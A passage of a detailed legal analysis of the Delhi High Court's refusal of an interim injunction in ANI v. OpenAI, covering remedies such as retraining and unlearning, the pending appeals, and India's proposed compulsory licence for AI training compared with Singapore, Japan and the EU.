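| Leave ANI's text out of new models | Find and filter the reports, including subscribers' copies | None |
| Prevent long verbatim copies in answers | Compare answers with ANI's archive before users see them | Same models, with a filter added |
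| Remove the articles' influence | Retrain the models without them, or withdraw the models | Replacement or loss |

The last order is far more burdensome than the others. All the training texts adjust the same parameters, so no part of the finished model corresponds to ANI's text alone. Deleting the articles from OpenAI's servers also leaves the model unchanged. The only sure way to remove the articles' influence is to train a new model without them, which for a large model takes months and enormous computing power.

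Researchers are developing methods, known as machine unlearning, to remove material from a model without fully retraining it. One approach trains the model further so that it assigns low probabilities to the unwanted passages. This can stop the model from reproducing them in ordinary use, but it may also damage related abilities, and it is hard to verify that nothing remains. Later training can sometimes bring memorised text back. A court that ordered OpenAI to remove ANI's articles from its models would therefore have trouble telling whether OpenAI had complied.

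This supports Justice Bansal's refusal to order anything drastic. But the most drastic order fits his findings least. He found no evidence that the models had memorised ANI's work, and the only reproduction he identified in training was the stored text. An order directed at that text could leave ChatGPT running as before. Justice Bansal did not examine the narrower orders in detail or estimate their costs.

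An order would still place some burden on OpenAI. The company would need a copy of ANI's archive to search for matches in its data, and some copies would be hard to find because subscribers had edited them. Thousands of other publishers could also make similar requests. These are reasons to draft an order carefully, and perhaps to refuse one where the claimant's case is weak.

### The harm to the public

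Justice Bansal treated the public interest as a fourth consideration, citing three decisions about patents on medicines. He thought an injunction would hurt "millions of users of ChatGPT in India", many of whom use it without paying, and hold back the development of Indian language models.

The comparison with medicines is loose. An injunction in a patent case can keep a cheaper drug from patients who need it. An order about ANI's articles would take ChatGPT away from its users only if OpenAI had to withdraw it to comply. Ramanujan warned about a "blanket injunction", and that warning is a much weaker argument against a limited one.

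The judge also wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences from multiple sources, but he cited no figures. OpenAI already has licences from several publishers, so a company of its size can evidently afford a few. The worry is more convincing for a small Indian developer that would have to negotiate with hundreds of copyright owners, the situation Scaria and the Broadband India Forum had in mind. However, an injunction against OpenAI would not bind that developer. It would affect Indian companies mainly by encouraging other owners to sue them.

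In its appeal, ANI argues that the finding of public harm is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that ANI's articles are a minuscule part of its training data. OpenAI can reply that the harm would come from the precedent and the work of removing the articles, regardless of their value. That reply seems fair, but it needs evidence of how much work removal would take, and the judge cited none.

On the material he had, Justice Bansal was probably right to refuse what ANI asked for. ANI had not documented its losses, and an urgent order could not undo training that had finished. His reasoning gives much less support for refusing every kind of interim order.

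### The appeals so far

A party that is refused an interim injunction may appeal before the trial. ANI did so by early September 2026, within the 60 days that the Commercial Courts Act allows. The appeal was first due before the Division Bench on 8 September, according to Jha's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*. The next date was 14 September, according to Business Standard's *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14* (2026), but the hearing took place on 15 September.

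On 15 September, Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora issued notice, formally calling on OpenAI to respond. This did not mean that they thought ANI would win. The Hindustan Times's *Delhi HC refuses any ex-parte order* (2026) reports that they refused to restrain OpenAI immediately because it had to be heard first. Courts reserve *ex parte* orders, which are made after hearing only one side, for emergencies, and ANI would have struggled to show an emergency almost two years after filing its suit.

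OpenAI's filing of 21 November asks the bench to overturn the finding that Indian copyright law can cover its training in the United States. Although a party that got the order it wanted normally has nothing to appeal, Indian procedure lets the respondent in an appeal challenge findings that went against it, and OpenAI seems to be doing this. ANI told Reuters that the appeal would test whether a company earning billions could "shelter behind the fair dealing exception", according to The Express Tribune.

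The bench had listed the case for 5 December, a Saturday. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court rolls back decision to work on Saturdays* reports that the court had planned to sit on the first and third Saturdays of each month, but its judges put the plan on hold in July. The bench chose the date two months later, so it may have intended a special sitting. No outcome had emerged by the end of that day, and it is unclear whether the hearing went ahead. Under the Commercial Courts Act, appeal courts should try to decide such cases within six months of filing, which would be about early March 2027, but these cases often take longer.

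### How far the Division Bench can go

ANI's appeal is a review of the judge's decision, not a fresh hearing of its application. The leading authority on such appeals is *Wander v. Antox* (1990), a dispute over the trade name of a calcium tablet. A single judge in Madras had refused an interim injunction, a Division Bench had granted it, and the Supreme Court restored the refusal. It held that an interim injunction is at the first judge's discretion, and that an appeal court should not replace a reasonable decision just because it would have decided differently. An appeal court may intervene if the judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored the settled legal principles on interim injunctions.

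Under *Wander*, ANI would find it difficult to attack the ruling on the balance of convenience. Reasonable judges could disagree about how much weight to give the licence offer or the block list, and the Division Bench would have to accept either view. Much the same applies to Justice Bansal's comparison of ChatGPT's answers with ANI's articles. ANI would do better to argue that he failed to consider something he had to, such as a narrower order.

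Errors of law are different, because a judge has no discretion to misread a statute. Whether "private or personal use, including research" can cover a company's training of a commercial model is largely a question of what the words mean, so the Division Bench can reject Justice Bansal's reading without finding it unreasonable. The territorial question in OpenAI's challenge is similar. OpenAI may reply that there was no settled principle for the judge to ignore, and that a provisional reading of an untested clause also deserves some deference. That reply seems weak where the facts are undisputed, but it could persuade the bench to leave a hard question for trial.

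Some issues involve both law and judgment. Which factors determine whether a dealing is fair is a legal question, but applying them to ANI's business requires judgment. ANI therefore has a better chance arguing that the judge should have considered the market for licences than arguing that he underestimated its losses.

ANI might not get an injunction even if it wins on fair dealing. If the bench held that Section 52 does not protect the training copies, ANI would probably have a *prima facie* case on storage, provided that the Act applies to the American servers. The bench would then have to reconsider the balance of convenience or send the application back to Justice Bansal. It could still refuse an injunction because money would be an adequate remedy, or order a deposit. The ruling on fair dealing might help ANI more than an injunction would, since it would strengthen ANI's position in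 licence negotiations and at trial.

If the bench upheld the fair dealing finding, single judges in Delhi would have to take its reading of the Act seriously in later cases, and courts elsewhere in India would probably follow the reasoning if they found it persuasive. But the bench could dismiss ANI's appeal on the balance of convenience alone, which would leave the fair dealing finding as one judge's provisional view. If the bench accepted OpenAI's territorial argument, it would not need to decide fair dealing, and ANI's suit in Delhi would be mainly about ChatGPT's answers. Whoever loses can ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal.

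### What remains for the trial

Justice Bansal wrote that his observations would have "no bearing on the final outcome" of the suit. At trial, ANI can try to show that the models memorised its older reports, and OpenAI will have to support its account of how it stored and used those reports. Witnesses will be cross-examined for the first time. The court may also have to decide what a licence for the articles would have cost, in which case the $7.5 million letter would be relevant again as evidence about damages.

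ANI's suit also makes claims outside the four issues framed for the injunction. ThePrint lists unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI kept a benefit gained unfairly at ANI's expense, and unfair competition through the use of ANI's news to inform ChatGPT's subscribers. Both claims might avoid the fair dealing defence, but the second will be difficult because in *Akuate v. Star India* (2013) a Division Bench of the same court rejected a broadcaster's attempt to control live cricket scores through unfair competition law. It held that the Copyright Act ruled out such a right, and ANI would have to explain why reports of the day's news are different.

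## The government's plan for compulsory licences

Parliament could amend the Copyright Act before ANI's suit comes to trial. On 8 December 2025, while Justice Bansal was still hearing argument, a government department published a plan to let AI developers train on any work they can lawfully access, with or without the owner's consent, in return for a royalty. Such an arrangement is a compulsory licence. India already has one for broadcasting under Section 31D of the Act, which since 2012 has let radio and television stations play songs without the owners' permission if they pay an official rate.

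The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which administers copyright, appointed a committee to study AI and copyright in April 2025. The plan appears in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the first half of a working paper. Two of the committee's eight members also had roles in ANI's case: Ramanujan, one of the amici, and Ameet Datta, a lawyer for the DNPA. The committee noted the case but thought that waiting for final judgments, in Delhi or abroad, "may not be optimal".

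### How the licence would work

The licence would cover the training of generative AI and nothing else, so ANI could still sue over answers that copy its articles. For training, owners could not refuse. The scheme has five steps:

1. A developer trains on works it has lawfully accessed, without asking anyone.
2. It files a form describing its training data.
3. Once it earns money from the model, it pays a percentage of its worldwide revenue to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Rights holders would form this body and the government would designate it.
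4. CRCAT uses the developers' forms to divide the money among its member organisations, one for each class of work, such as literary works or sound recordings.
5. Each organisation pays the owners who have registered their works with it, whether or not they are members.

A committee appointed by the government would set the percentage, and courts could review its decision. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, by the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, objects that developers and rights holders would have only one seat each. The centre also thinks revising the rate every three years is too slow for this industry.

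The lawful access condition would bar developers from bypassing paywalls, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. A developer that buys an ordinary newspaper subscription has lawful access, but the subscription terms may forbid AI training. The licence would probably override such terms, since the committee did not want owners to be able to withhold their works, but this would need to be written into the statute.

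The plan also covers past training. LiveLaw reports that developers would owe royalties on systems already on the market and earning money. But the lawful access condition would apply only to future training. The Cyril Shroff Centre points out that a developer that had trained on pirated books could pay the royalty and receive a licence for that training. The committee suggested letting the courts deal with past access, but the centre doubts that judges could find infringement once Parliament had licensed the training retroactively.

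A retroactive licence could end ANI's claim over training, leaving it with a share of a royalty pool instead of the chance of damages or a permanent injunction.

### What a news agency might receive

The committee did not propose a rate, so the figures here are purely illustrative. A registered owner's share, if every work counts equally, would be:

payment = revenue × royalty rate × share for the class of work × (owner's works ÷ all registered works in the class)

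Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of 100 billion rupees and the rate is 1%. CRCAT would then receive 1 billion rupees. If 40% goes to literary works, which include news reports, their share is 400 million rupees. If two million literary works are registered, each earns 200 rupees. A news agency with 100,000 registered reports would receive 20 million rupees a year from this developer, which happens to equal the initial damages ANI claimed.

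The payment depends heavily on how many works other people register. If registrations rose from two million to 20 million, the agency's payment would fall from 20 million rupees to 2 million. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects a flood of claims, because owners would not have to show that a developer had used their work, and people could register text written by a chatbot. The payment also depends on the royalty applying to worldwide revenue. If it applied only to Indian revenue, and India supplied 5% of the developer's total, the agency's original 20 million rupees would fall to 1 million.

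The organisations could instead pay more for valuable works. The committee suggested measuring value by factors such as website traffic, citations, awards and the number of licences sold. Traffic would undervalue ANI because many people read its reports on subscribers' sites, but counting licences would suit it well. The centre objects that a work's popularity may have little to do with its value for training.

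Registration also raises a treaty problem. The Berne Convention forbids members to make the enjoyment or exercise of copyright depend on formalities. Because owners cannot refuse to let their work be used for training, the royalty is all that remains of their right over training. Unregistered owners would lose that too, even if they kept the copyright itself, as the government could argue.

### Why the committee rejected the alternatives

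Neither the technology industry nor the content industry had asked for this plan. Most of the technology companies that the committee consulted wanted a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which would let them train without permission or payment. A few would have accepted an exception that let owners opt out. The content industry's representatives unanimously preferred voluntary licensing, in which owners choose whether to license their work and at what price.

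According to DPIIT, the committee rejected a general exception for text and data mining because it would leave creators unable to seek payment. The committee thought such an exception especially unwise for a country with a rich cultural heritage and a growing content industry.

The committee's objections to an opt-out were more practical. Large publishers can use one, but small creators may not know about it and have no way to check whether developers respect it. Once someone has copied a work and removed the information identifying its owner, an opt-out on the original page doesn't protect the copy. ANI has this problem with copies of its work on subscribers' websites. The committee also worried that too many opt-outs would leave developers with poor and unrepresentative data.

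The committee rejected voluntary licensing because long negotiations are expensive, particularly for start-ups. It also did not want to rely on fair dealing. Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* explains that the committee saw fair dealing as a defence that courts must assess case by case, which gives developers little certainty about what they can train on.

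Some of the committee's objections to an opt-out also apply to its own plan. It argued that an opt-out would need detailed disclosure of training data, which could burden developers, but its royalty scheme needs disclosure too. It also objected that an opt-out weakens the owner's exclusive right, but a compulsory licence takes away the owner's right to refuse. The committee's better argument is that its plan pays people who would never have managed to opt out or negotiate.

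Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted a text and data mining exception for commercial and non-commercial training, if the developer had lawful access and acted in good faith. Owners of freely accessible online works could opt out by posting a machine-readable notice where they publish them. Owners of other material could reserve their rights by contract. Nasscom's proposal would have let ANI refuse only copying that took place after it posted the notice.

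### The exceptions in Singapore, Japan and the EU

Other legislatures have adopted versions of the exception the committee rejected. Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 has an exception for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The exception covers commercial training, but the developer needs lawful access to the works. Copyright owners cannot exclude the exception by contract.

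Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits uses, such as data analysis, whose purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work. The exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Official guidance gives the example of copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis. A news agency that sold its archive as training data might therefore have a better case in Japan than one that sold only news.

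The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. Anyone else may mine lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online material requires a machine-readable notice.

| Law or proposal | May companies train commercially? | Can the owner refuse? | Does the owner get a royalty? |
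|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | No general opt-out | No |
| EU | Yes | Yes, by reserving the right | Only by agreement |
| DPIIT committee's plan | Yes | No | Yes, from a shared pool |

Justice Bansal's reading of fair dealing is closest to the Japanese approach, because it allows commercial training without payment but lets a court consider harm. Singapore's legislators went further by leaving a separate fairness test out of their exception. In August 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Law asked in *Public Consultation on AI and IP* (2026) how developers, companies that deploy AI and users should share responsibility when a system's output infringes copyright.

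### Objections to the plan

DPIIT extended the public comment deadline by a month, to 6 February 2026 (Storyboard18, *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*, 2026). The responses varied widely.

APRA AMCOS, a music rights organisation in Australia and New Zealand, reports that CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and other creators' groups sharply opposed the plan because it removes individual consent. A royalty would not satisfy a composer who doesn't want an AI company to use a song at any price, or a publisher who wants to license one developer exclusively. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the Indian plan, compares it with a milder draft decree that Spain's government withdrew in January 2025.

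A licensing scheme can pay creators and still let them refuse the use of their work. According to APRA AMCOS, a bill passed by Brazil's Senate combines an opt-out with collective licensing and adjusts payments to the AI company's size. It would give copyright owners more choice than the Indian plan, though small creators might still fail to use the opt-out.

Others thought the plan too hard on developers. *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, recommends an opt-out for publicly accessible data and commercial licences for proprietary collections. The Cyril Shroff Centre fears that companies will train abroad, where it thinks the Copyright Act does not apply. They could still sell their chatbots to Indians, while competitors that trained in India would have to pay.

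Justice Bansal's finding on the Act's reach, which OpenAI is contesting, would make it harder for developers to avoid the licence by copying works abroad. Parliament could also solve the problem by charging developers for selling AI services in India instead of for copying works there. The Indian Constitution allows laws with effects abroad if they have a real connection with India. But such a charge would look more like a tax than a copyright licence, and calculating it on worldwide revenue would be hard to justify.

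### Whether one licence meets the court's concern about cost

Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* contrasts the committee's plan with Justice Bansal's remark that needing licences from many sources would make model development uneconomic. But the committee had a similar worry, and proposed a single licence because it thought developers could not negotiate with every source.

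The judge's remark combines the cost of making agreements with the cost of the works themselves. A blanket licence greatly reduces the cost of making agreements. If a start-up needed agreements with 500 publishers, at 200,000 rupees each in legal fees, it would spend 100 million rupees before paying for any articles. Under the plan, it would file a form and deal with one organisation. Completing the form might still be expensive, since training data contain duplicates, works whose copyright has expired and films that incorporate several other works.

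Developers would still owe the royalty, and whether they could afford it depends on a rate nobody has set. A percentage of revenue is at least easier to bear than a fixed fee. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, Himani Pande, the DPIIT official who chaired the committee, says CRCAT would collect nothing until a developer commercialised its model. But a company can have revenue and still lose money. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) suggested exempting developers below a minimum revenue, and the Cyril Shroff Centre supports this. The exemption would address much of the concern about small Indian companies.

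Basing the charge on worldwide revenue is more worrying for a global company, because under "one nation, one licence" it would need a separate licence in each country that adopted the scheme. If 30 countries copied India and each charged 1% of worldwide revenue, a developer would owe 30%. The total would stay near 1% if each country charged only for revenue earned there.

A blanket licence resolves the judge's objection to having many licences, but not a general objection to paying. His remark supports only the first objection, since he had no evidence about the price of a compulsory licence.

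### Whether the ruling weakens the case for paying

The committee did not decide whether training already counts as fair dealing. Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper*, calls this a basic defect because the committee designed a remedy without showing that existing law recognises a wrong. Agrawal appeared for Flux Labs, which argued on OpenAI's side in Delhi. Before the ruling, the Cyril Shroff Centre made a similar point and suggested that training could count as private use, as Justice Bansal later held.

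His ruling strengthens this criticism. A developer with a good fair dealing defence does not infringe copyright and needs no licence, so adding a licence to the Act would not make every developer pay. Parliament would also have to say that developers owe the royalty even when Section 52 protects their copying, or exclude commercial AI training from fair dealing.

Parliament can require payment even for a lawful use. Many European countries let people copy music and films for private use, and charge a levy on devices or blank media to compensate copyright owners. The case for an AI royalty can rest on the same idea, that creators should share in the value of an industry that depends on their work. In the July ruling, Justice Bansal interpreted the Act as it stands and did not consider whether creators ought to be paid.

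The ruling probably matters more to the politics of the plan. Before July, a compulsory licence offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for royalties. They now have much of that protection without paying, at least for freely accessible pages, so they have less reason to accept a licence. Publishers have lost bargaining power and may find a guaranteed royalty more attractive than they did in 2025. If the Division Bench overturned the ruling, these incentives would reverse.

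Developers still face some risk. Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), an opinion piece published two weeks after the ruling, warns them not to infringe copyright by misreading an interim order. The Cyril Shroff Centre also notes that many developers buy datasets from companies that copy works to sell them. Those sellers would find it harder to claim private use. If large companies respond by doing all their own scraping, small developers will be at a disadvantage, and a licence that also covered dataset suppliers would help them more than the ruling does.

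### What the government has done since July 2026

The government has changed its position before. In February 2024 the commerce ministry, which includes DPIIT, considered existing law adequate and said developers needed permission for commercial uses outside fair dealing, according to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*. After the committee had finished its first paper, the junior commerce minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that the government was reviewing whether the Act could deal with generative AI, Thyagarajan reports for Bar and Bench.

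The plan then stalled. The committee's second paper, on who owns AI-generated works and who is liable when they infringe, was due in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that it was still not ready on 4 October. This also delays the royalty plan, because officials had expected to propose amending the Copyright Act only after both papers. By early December there were no reports of a final version of the first paper or of a draft copyright bill.

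Ministers have been more active on general AI regulation. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* lists its subjects as safety, deepfakes, psychological risks, skills and inclusive development, and does not mention copyright. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold and that a law was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, which the ministry attributed to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A new AI law could include copyright, but Vaishnaw's ministry does not administer the Copyright Act.

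Parliament could override the July ruling by amending Section 52. It cannot declare a judgment wrong, but the Supreme Court has long accepted that Parliament can change the law on which a judgment rests, even retroactively. A retroactive royalty would almost certainly lead to constitutional challenges. Publishers would complain that they had lost their lawsuits, and developers that they owed money for training they had believed was lawful. An amendment limited to future training would be safer, and would leave the courts to decide what OpenAI owes ANI, if anything, for the articles it has already used.
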